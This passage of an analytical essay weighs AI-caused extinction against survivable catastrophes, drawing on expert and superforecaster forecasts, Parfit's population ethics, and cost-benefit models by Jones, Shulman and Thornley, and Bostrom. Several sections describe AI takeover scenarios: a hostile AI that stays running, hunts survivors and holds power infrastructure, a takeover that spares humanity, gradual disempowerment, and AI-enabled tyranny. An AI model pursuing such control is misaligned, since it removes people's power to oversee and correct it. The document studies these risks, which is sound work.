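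Rodriguez's reasoning works best for a hazard that has ended, whereas an AI system that caused a collapse might still be running. The survivors' fates would not be independent in that case, because the same system could search for every group. Even a 5% chance that it found and killed them all would make extinction about 150 times as likely as in the example with 800 groups. It could also prevent recovery without killing anyone else, by keeping control of the power stations and factories that people would need. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has stopped, in which case $r$ is 2%, and a 10% chance that it is still running, in which case $r$ is 80%. The average is 9.8%, and about four-fifths of that comes from the case where the system is still running. Even if the system has stopped, people who rebuild might eventually make another one. Some of the project's sceptics gave weight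 to a future in which humanity recovers and then either controls AI or never develops it again.

### Permanent loss with few deaths

An outcome can also be irreversible without killing close to a tenth of humanity. The catastrophe forecasts exclude such outcomes, so no value of $r$ in the table can account for them, and they have to be added separately.

Forecasts of existential catastrophe can also omit futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One worried participant in the 2023 project lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that didn't immediately kill everyone. They tentatively gave such a takeover a 10% chance and imagined, for instance, that AI might keep humans alive for the sake of trade with distant aliens. That future would probably not have met the project's definition of existential catastrophe, but it would be permanent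 disempowerment if people never regained control.

A takeover could be gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society without any single breakthrough in AI. For example, a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work than governments do now, so it would have less reason to listen to them. People could reverse any one step in this process, but each step leaves them with less power to reverse the next. Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still prevent this, but only with a great deal of research, regulation and international cooperation.

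*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual route to collapse, whereas Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh argues that false information, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs could accumulate, each doing limited damage but together weakening markets, democratic institutions and trust. Eventually a modest shock might spread from one weakened system to another and cause a collapse from which nobody recovers.

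If Kasirzadeh is right, small disasters can also add to the risk of permanent collapse. The 2026 panel's medians imply about a 60% chance that AI causes a major harm event by 2050 but no catastrophe. If 1% of those cases led to permanent collapse, they would add 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an irreversible disaster, more than half of the 1.1% that the 2022 AI experts gave to extinction by the same date. But the 1% is invented, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much damage would bring society to the critical point. Her argument also depends on harm accumulating faster than people repair it. Small disasters can lead people to build better protections, but they can also weaken society, and which effect is stronger probably varies by type of harm.

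*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human control or institutions weaken. This is a problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because AI needs chip factories, electricity and investors, and if those failed, AI progress might stall before the damage became permanent. The objection is weaker against the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, because their institutions could keep running efficiently while no longer serving people.

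### Democratic backsliding

Permanent authoritarian rule is another irreversible outcome that need not kill many people. The 2026 panel forecast a related outcome, how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of at least four, which would mean two of today's eight largest democracies turning authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more. Forecasters who expected higher totals argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

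A country that turns authoritarian by 2040 could be a democracy again by 2060. Germany, Italy and Japan are among the eight democracies in the question, and all three were under authoritarian rule in 1940. Foreign armies ended those regimes, and elections or revolts have ended others. To be permanent, a regime would have to protect itself from both its own people and foreign rivals. AI surveillance might help it control its people, but protection from rivals would probably require control of the whole world or a lasting arrangement among authoritarian states. If exactly four of the ten large economies were authoritarian, the other six would remain outside their control.

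The forecast still has some bearing on irreversible disasters, because a world with more authoritarian governments and better tools of repression has fewer ways to recover. The panel did not estimate the chance of permanent world tyranny. But suppose AI progress is rapid, and one in a hundred of the cases with four or more authoritarian states ends that way. That would add 0.25 percentage points to the probability of an irreversible disaster. Superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%, so even a small chance that tyranny becomes permanent could matter by comparison.

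### Where sceptics and worried experts agree

In the 2023 project, the median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the 11 worried experts and 0.12% among the 11 sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes, and the table shows the median forecasts for 2100. Life satisfaction is the average rating, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their lives. In 2020–2022, that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

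| Outcome by 2100 | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Life satisfaction below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Life satisfaction below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

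The groups disagree far more about extinction than about anything else. The sceptics even thought very low life satisfaction was more likely than the worried experts did. If the medians are added up, which gives only a rough guide, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the worried experts' total and less than 1% of the sceptics'.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked for the chance of at least one of the six outcomes over longer periods.

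| Period | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The worried experts put the chance of at least one bad outcome over the whole millennium at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. (The sceptics' estimates for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, because medians of separate answers needn't be consistent.) Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk is therefore about when the harm will come and how severe it will be. Sceptics thought AI would take much longer to gain physical abilities and replace people in every important task than to outperform people in most mental work. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried experts' was 2045. Three sceptics answered "never", and some participants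 didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) rightly concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years, but those sceptics may not have expected it to be irreversible. A population can grow back after halving, and a century of misery can end. The survey didn't ask how long these outcomes would last, so two people could both answer 30% while one imagined a permanent dystopia and the other fifty terrible years.

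Whether humanity would recover matters much more for the sceptics' estimate of irreversible outcomes than for the worried experts'. Suppose 10% of the disasters that leave survivors proved permanent. Using the sums of the medians for 2100, the worried experts' total for irreversible outcomes would rise only from 15.5% to 16.3%. The sceptics' total would rise more than thirteenfold, from 0.06% to 0.81%, and nearly all of it would come from disasters that leave survivors. The worried experts' total would then be about 20 times the sceptics', down from about 260 times, with both groups' extinction forecasts unchanged.

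## How much worse is extinction than a disaster with survivors?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to believe the reverse.

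On deaths alone, the majority would be right. In a world of eight billion people, the first 99% is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1% is 80 million. Parfit's argument is about what comes afterwards:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.
2. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If its whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.
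3. After a war that kills 99%, the survivors can rebuild and live out most of that history. After a war that kills everyone, nobody can.
4. The rest of that history is worth far more than anything the smaller war destroys.

Parfit thought two very different groups would accept his conclusion. Classical utilitarians would accept it because extinction removes most of the happiness there could ever be. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would accept it because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he considered the youngest and least advanced of these subjects.

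He doesn't argue for the third step, and the conclusion depends on it. Let $F$ be the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, with each one counted as equal to a death, and let $r$ again be the chance that the survivors never recover. In billions, the first 99% of deaths costs $7.92 + rF$ and the last 1% costs $0.08 + (1-r)F$. The last 1% is worse only if

$$(1-2r)F > 7.84$$

If recovery is certain, $F$ has to exceed only 7.84 billion, which is less than one century of births. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) estimates more than ten billion births this century. But if the survivors are more likely than not to fail, no value of $F$ is large enough, because the smaller war would already destroy most of the future's expected value. Rodriguez's work on collapse suggests that $r$ is well below one half for a war, though it might not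 be if a hostile AI system were still running.

### Do other people agree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students a version of Parfit's question. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left out the nuclear war, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged which difference was greater.

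Some participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The researchers also gave the plain and utopian versions to 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater one.

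| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. The zebra result supports this, because people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so think more about the species. The sterilisation result is weaker evidence, since chance could explain the difference among Americans.

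The reminder and the utopian version are harder to interpret because they changed more than people's attention. The plain version doesn't mention recovery, while the reminder tells people that survivors could recover and the utopian version guarantees it. A participant who assumed that losing 80% of humanity would end civilisation permanently had good reason to disagree with Parfit, and correcting that assumption could change her answer without changing her values. Even after the reminder, half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him, so neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation.

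The existential-risk group's 86% comes from only 28 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and similar channels. Many of them had probably come across Parfit's argument before.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much priority preventing extinction deserves, but did not repeat the comparison. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants thought extinction in the next century would be bad, compared with 78% in Schubert and colleagues' earlier American sample. When Americans ranked eight social problems, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and their median threshold for making its prevention the top priority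 was 30%.

In a separate experiment, some Americans took a short course in expected value, and most of them could do the calculations afterwards. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, they gave a median answer of 20%, compared with 22% among people who hadn't taken the course. The two groups also gave extinction almost the same priority relative to other social problems. The loss of all human progress was one of the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction is bad, and this is close to the view of Parfit's second group. Many people therefore seem to value the future but don't appear to multiply its value by a probability when they set priorities.

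### What different theories count as the loss

Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's existence is a loss. For four families of theories, the table shows which losses count besides the deaths of people now alive, and whether extinction differs from near-extinction in kind or only in number.

| View | Further loss from extinction | Difference from near-extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | All the welfare of future people | Number only, but a vast number |
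| Person-affecting view | None | Number only, and a small one |
| Critical-level view | Future welfare above a set level per life | Number only, possibly in extinction's favour |
| Humanity's projects or continuity | Something that needs people to carry it on | Kind |

On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of all the welfare in it, including that of people who might never be born. Extinction therefore differs from any other large loss of life only in that it also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom's ranking of existential risks relies on adding up lives in this way, regardless of when people live. Greaves and colleagues defend this disregard for timing by arguing that if you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two in a hundred years, with no other effects, you should save the two.

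The total view also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. This conclusion is hard to avoid. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, and ten billion more are added with a welfare of 50, living elsewhere and affecting nobody. It is hard to believe that the extra people make the world worse. Giving all 20 billion a welfare of 80 then seems to be an improvement, because the worse-off half gain 30 each while the others lose only 20. So the resulting population is not worse than the original, even though everyone in it is worse off than the original ten billion were. If adding the extra people made the world better, and not just no worse, repeating these steps leads to a better world in which lives are barely worth living.

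Parfit refused to accept this and admitted he hadn't found a theory that solved the problem. But his claim about extinction doesn't depend on the total view, because people who value science and art more than the sum of happiness can accept it too.

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Greaves and colleagues adapt a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, that we should care about "making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view, nobody suffers from not being born, so the last 1% of deaths adds only 80 million victims. The absence of a next generation is a loss only to people now alive who wanted one.

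Parfit's main objection is the non-identity problem. Suppose a country chooses a cheap energy policy that kills many people centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy made none of them worse off. On a narrow person-affecting view, there are then no grounds for condemning the policy, a result Parfit calls "clearly false" in a recorded talk. The objection is strong, but it concerns how well future people live. Someone can agree that we should avoid harming future people and still deny that we should make sure future people exist.

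A related view gives bad lives more weight than good ones. In the extreme version, a miserable life makes the world worse, but a happy one makes it no better. If 1% of 100 trillion future people would be miserable, extinction would prevent a trillion bad lives, far more than the eight billion people it would kill. Greaves and colleagues accept that on some such views, extinction might count as good.

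Critical-level views reach a similar result by a different route. They count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level $c$, so the loss from extinction is

$$F \times (\bar{w} - c)$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average welfare of future people. If the average is 10 and the critical level is 8, each future life counts for a fifth of what it would on the total view. This hardly matters when $F$ is in the trillions. But if the critical level is 11, the loss becomes a gain, and a larger future makes extinction look better. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs to know how good future lives will be much more than how many there will be.

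The remaining views value something that humanity carries on, such as its knowledge, its art or simply its existence. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a version in which humanity's survival matters for its own sake and not because it adds happy lives. A disaster that leaves enough people to recover interrupts what humanity carries on, while extinction ends it. That is a difference in kind, but it doesn't determine how large the loss is. One person might think the end of humanity is as bad as a billion additional deaths, while someone else might think it is as bad as a hundred billion. These views also differ on permanent collapse. If a few million people survived as farmers with Bronze Age living standards, humanity would continue to exist but its scientific progress would not resume.

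### How many future lives would tip the balance

Let $p$ be the probability of extinction, $N$ the number of people alive, $q$ the probability of a catastrophe with survivors and $D$ its average death toll. Counting future lives as well as deaths, extinction's share of the expected harm is

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(N+F)}{p(N+F) + qD}$$

With the 2022 medians and the power-law averages from earlier, $qD$ is 218 million for the AI experts and about 39.8 million for the superforecasters. Extinction accounts for 90% of the total when $p(N+F)$ is nine times $qD$:

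$$\text{AI experts: } F = \frac{9 \times 218 \text{ million}}{0.03} - 8 \text{ billion} \approx 57 \text{ billion}$$

$$\text{Superforecasters: } F = \frac{9 \times 39.8 \text{ million}}{0.0038} - 8 \text{ billion} \approx 86 \text{ billion}$$

At ten billion births a century, that is about six centuries for the experts and nine for the superforecasters.

| Future lives lost ($F$) | Equivalent in births | AI experts: extinction's share | Superforecasters: extinction's share |
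|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 52% | 43% |
| 10 billion | One century | 71% | 63% |
| 57 billion | About six centuries | 90% | 86% |
| 86 billion | About nine centuries | 93% | 90% |
| 100 trillion | A million years | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Counting even one century of future births makes extinction the larger part of expected harm under both groups' forecasts. So a person who accepts the superforecasters' low probabilities and cares about the next thousand years would still attribute most of the expected harm to extinction.

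Published estimates of $F$ are far higher than 86 billion. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, note that if humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, it would have over 200,000 years left, enough for about 20 trillion people. Greaves and colleagues reach 100 trillion by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the next billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gets the same number from a million years at 11 billion people a century, assuming nobody ever settles beyond Earth.

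With space settlement and digital minds included, Newberry's estimate of future lives rises to about $10^{30}$. He thinks even an extreme sceptic, who sees a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, should expect $10^{28}$ lives. But by his own figures, settling the Solar System gives $10^{27}$ lives, so a one-in-10,000 chance of it gives an expected $10^{23}$. Digital minds add almost nothing to this, because his sceptic assigns them a trillionth of humanity's resources.

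Larger estimates count possible lives, not expected ones. In *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, Bostrom assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. Newberry reports the result as $10^{35}$ lives, or $10^{58}$ with digital minds, and points out that neither figure is multiplied by its probability.

These disagreements hardly affect how harm divides between extinction and survivable disasters. If $F$ is 100 trillion, counting each future life as a thousandth of a present one would reduce the effective $F$ to 100 billion, and extinction's share would still be 94% for the experts and 91% for the superforecasters. The assumption that matters most is that later dangers decline. Newberry cites Ord's estimate of around a 17% chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect only five or six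 more centuries, and $F$ would be 50 to 60 billion. Ord puts the total long-run risk at about 50%, so he evidently expects the risk per century to fall.

AI raises a further difficulty because the systems that replaced humanity might have lives worth living. If digital minds count towards $F$, as they do in Newberry's largest estimates, human extinction doesn't automatically eliminate a future full of them. How much is lost depends on whether those minds are conscious and how well their lives go. A consistent supporter of the total view has to take this into account, though someone who values only human continuity does not.

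The size of $F$ also affects how people spend money. Greaves and colleagues imagine that £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of an AI outcome that makes the future nearly worthless by 0.001%. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, each life saved costs £1 in expectation. If the same outcome killed everyone now alive and only those deaths counted, the cost would be £12,500 a life. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate of about £2,500 per life saved for the best global health charities, so the choice between funding the AI work and the charities depends on whether future people count. The 0.001% is an assumption, though, and nobody has measured what such grants achieve.

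### Permanent collapse

The formula treats every catastrophe with survivors as temporary. If a fraction $r$ of them are permanent and destroy the whole future, the irreversible tail's share of expected harm becomes

$$\text{tail share} = \frac{p(N+F) + qr(D+F)}{p(N+F) + q(D+rF)}$$

If $r$ is 10% and $F$ keeps the values that gave extinction a 90% share, the irreversible tail accounts for about 93% of expected harm in both groups' forecasts. Extinction's share falls to 73% for the experts and 65% for the superforecasters, and permanent collapse makes up the rest of the tail.

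Once $F$ is in the trillions, the number of people who die at the start hardly affects the result. The expected harms from extinction and permanent collapse are then proportional to their probabilities, $p$ and $qr$. The two harms are equal when $r$ is 33% on the experts' medians and 22% on the superforecasters'. A longtermist who trusts the superforecasters should therefore care a great deal about whether survivors can rebuild.

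However, permanent collapse would not necessarily destroy the whole future. On the total view, a million years of modest farming lives would preserve part of $F$. A permanent tyranny in which most people's lives were worse than not living at all would be a loss greater than $F$, and so worse than extinction.

Such a tyranny could also matter to people who don't think that creating happy people is good. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains that Greaves and MacAskill can make their case without that premise, by assuming that a large future population will exist regardless and considering how well those people would live. On the narrow person-affecting view, the tyranny would still have no victims, because it would also change who was born. But someone who thinks we should care about the welfare of whoever comes later, though we needn't ensure that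 anyone does, could reasonably consider it more important to prevent a permanent AI-backed dictatorship than to prevent extinction.

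## Does extinction still dominate if only people alive today count?

If only people alive today count, extinction no longer clearly dominates expected deaths from AI by 2100, based on the 2022 tournament's median forecasts. It accounts for 52% of those deaths using the AI experts' medians and 43% using the superforecasters'. Extinction would kill only about ten times as many living people as the smallest AI catastrophe, so the probabilities matter as much as the death tolls.

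Economists have mostly studied two related questions: how much the present generation should pay to make AI safer, and how much danger it should accept in return for AI's benefits. Answering either requires putting a monetary value on a risk of death.

### What a 1% risk of death is worth

Suppose each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies infer it mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous work. It measures what people will pay for a little more safety, not what any particular person's life is worth.

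Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this price to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

$$1\% \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$100{,}000$$

per person. US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so this is more than a year's output. But the payment would protect all the years a person has left. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the cost over that time gives 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. He adds that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

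The same method works for the tournament's forecasts. An average person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe equals expected deaths divided by population. By 2100, that risk is about 5.7% on the AI experts' figures and 0.88% on the superforecasters'. At $10 million per life, eliminating the superforecasters' risk would be worth $88,000 per person, of which $38,000 is for extinction and $50,000 for catastrophes with survivors. Eliminating the experts' risk would be worth about $570,000 per person, but few people could pay that much, and a price per life derived from risks of 1 in 10,000 may not apply to such a large risk. The choice of price doesn't affect the split between extinction and survivable disasters, because it multiplies both equally.

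### How much to spend

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which probably nobody can do. Jones therefore assumes that prevention has diminishing returns. If people spend $x$ on it, the remaining chance of extinction is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if they spend nothing, $\varphi$ is the fraction that money can remove, and $\alpha$ is how effective the money is. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over a decade and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations, yet the best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

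| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| $5 million per life | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too low or prevention too ineffective.

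Someone who trusts the superforecasters could well be in that third. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, his approximate formula gives zero spending when the risk is below about 0.33%. The superforecasters put AI extinction by 2050 at 0.03%. Including catastrophes with survivors, using the power law that fits their medians, raises an average person's risk of dying from AI by 2050 to only about 0.18%. The AI experts' medians give about 2.3%, which would justify heavy spending.

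### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to future generations. They count events that kill at least five billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a total risk of 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Since such an event would kill at least five in nine people, they put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, ten times the risk from car accidents.

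They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious version of the calculation has three steps:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
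2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting means giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the package is worth around $517 billion to them alone. The benefits are over 20 times the cost under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable.

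The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which is their judgement. If the true reduction were less than about 0.06 points, the benefits in the cautious version would no longer cover the cost. The package also looks worse on the superforecasters' figures. Power laws fitted to their median forecasts imply about a 0.7% chance by 2100 that AI, nuclear war or disease kills five billion people. That is around 0.1% per decade, so the package would have to eliminate the danger completely to achieve the 0.1-point reduction.

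But some parts of the spending pass the cost-benefit test much more easily. Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion of the total. By the same cautious method, that money is well spent if it reduces the risk by just 0.0015 percentage points. Making another COVID-19 less likely could be enough on its own to justify the cost of the pandemic measures. COVID-19 was a survivable disaster, so this part of the case doesn't depend on any risk of extinction.

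Longtermists would also pay for prevention that is too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They would move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics, because Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear existential catastrophe. And they would build refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley believe the first two changes would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because governments would already have paid for the most effective measures. They add that one safeguard can leave less risk for another to remove. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

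### Why survivors don't affect the price

Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and another is certain to kill 80 million people chosen at random. Each person faces a 1% risk of death in both cases, so calculations using the value of a statistical life give the same figure, $100,000 per person. Yet only the first danger could end humanity. Jones (2023) acknowledges that his earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people intuitively disagree, and that following their intuition could mean accepting less extinction risk.

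If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone outside a refuge for 10,000 people, the refuge saves 100 lives in expectation, worth $1 billion at Jones's price of $10 million per life. If only people alive today count, a road-safety scheme that prevents 100 deaths is worth the same, even though only the refuge could prevent extinction.

People alive today may still care whether humanity continues after them, and cost-benefit analysis can include what they would pay for that. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion annually on refuges and similar projects. Including this willingness to pay makes extinction worse than the deaths alone, but only by the amount present people would pay.

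### Age and timing

Counting deaths also gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. Counting lost years of life instead can change the split, because extinction kills people of every age while a survivable disaster may not. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but a catastrophe with survivors mostly kills older people, who lose only 20 years each. Extinction's share of the harm then rises from 52% to 69% on the AI experts' forecasts, and from 43% to 60% on the superforecasters'. If the catastrophe mostly killed young adults with 50 years left, extinction's share would fall to 47% and 38%, respectively.

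A death count leaves out survivors' losses. If a catastrophe took away a tenth of the value of each survivor's remaining life, perhaps through hunger or poverty, extinction's share of expected harm would fall to about 47% using the experts' forecasts and 38% using the superforecasters'.

Timing matters more for the superforecasters, who placed over nine-tenths of this century's AI extinction risk after 2050. Many of the potential victims by then will be people who haven't been born yet, and someone who is 35 today would be 84 in 2075. Anyone who counts only people now alive should therefore give less weight to later disasters, even without discounting. US agencies also discount future benefits, at rates of 2% to 7% a year. The table roughly estimates the effect by placing all deaths before 2050 in 2038 and all later ones in 2075.

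| Discount rate | Weight of later deaths relative to earlier ones | AI experts: extinction's share | Superforecasters: extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52% | 43% |
| 3% | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| 7% | 8% | 50% | 24% |
| Ignore deaths after 2050 | 0% | 49% | 16% |

The experts' split hardly changes, because they expected early and late catastrophes to be similarly likely to kill everyone. On the superforecasters' figures, survivable disasters account for most of the harm in every row, and for about five-sixths of it if nothing after 2050 counts. So someone who trusts the superforecasters and cares only about people alive today has good reason to worry mainly about survivable disasters.

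Risk aversion alone does not change the split, because a cautious person will pay the same extra amount to avoid a 1% chance of death whether or not other people would die with her. The split changes only if she also thinks deaths are worse when they happen all at once. If she counts each death in an extinction as twice as bad as a death in a smaller disaster, for example, extinction's share rises to 69% on the experts' forecasts and 60% on the superforecasters'.

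### Risking extinction for longer lives

AI could also make people alive today much richer or help them live much longer, and some economists and philosophers argue that these benefits could justify accepting a considerable risk of extinction.

Jones's 2023 paper calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction worth accepting for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a risk-aversion coefficient. At a coefficient close to 1, each tenfold increase in consumption adds a similar amount to well-being, however rich people already are. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case.

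| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth isn't worth much danger, because there is a limit to how much people benefit from it. But extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, and halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Jones also counts people born later, at a discount, so his calculation isn't strictly limited to people alive today. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a commentary on the paper, Houlden (2024) finds that the case for accepting high risks weakens if people can pause to work on safety or if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

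Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately considers only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

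$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which allows a risk of up to 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In Bostrom's model each person's annual risk of death is constant, at $1/40$ before superintelligence and 0.07% afterwards. Discounting future years at 3% then reduces the limit to

$$1 - \frac{0.0007 + 0.03}{0.025 + 0.03} \approx 44\%$$

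With the same discount rate, someone who expects to live eight more years could accept a risk of about 80%, but a child who expects to live 70 more could accept only about 31%. An average for the whole population hides this conflict between the old and the young.

Bostrom recognises that the choice between now and never is also artificial. When he assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longer if the initial risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress. If the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

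Discussing Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one reader objected that counting life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. In reply, someone agreed that people have these wishes, but added that wanting one's parents to live well favours moving faster. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. This fear is compatible with Bostrom's arithmetic, in which a person who expects a high risk now and useful safety research later gains life expectancy by waiting.

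If Bostrom is right about the benefits, some survivable disasters would also harm people alive today far beyond the deaths they caused. Suppose an AI catastrophe killed two billion people and the survivors banned advanced AI for good. The survivors would keep their remaining 40 years but lose the chance of another 1,360, so the result would be nearly as bad as extinction for people alive today. A temporary ban would do much less harm, at least to those young enough to outlive it.

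### When extinction costs more than the deaths

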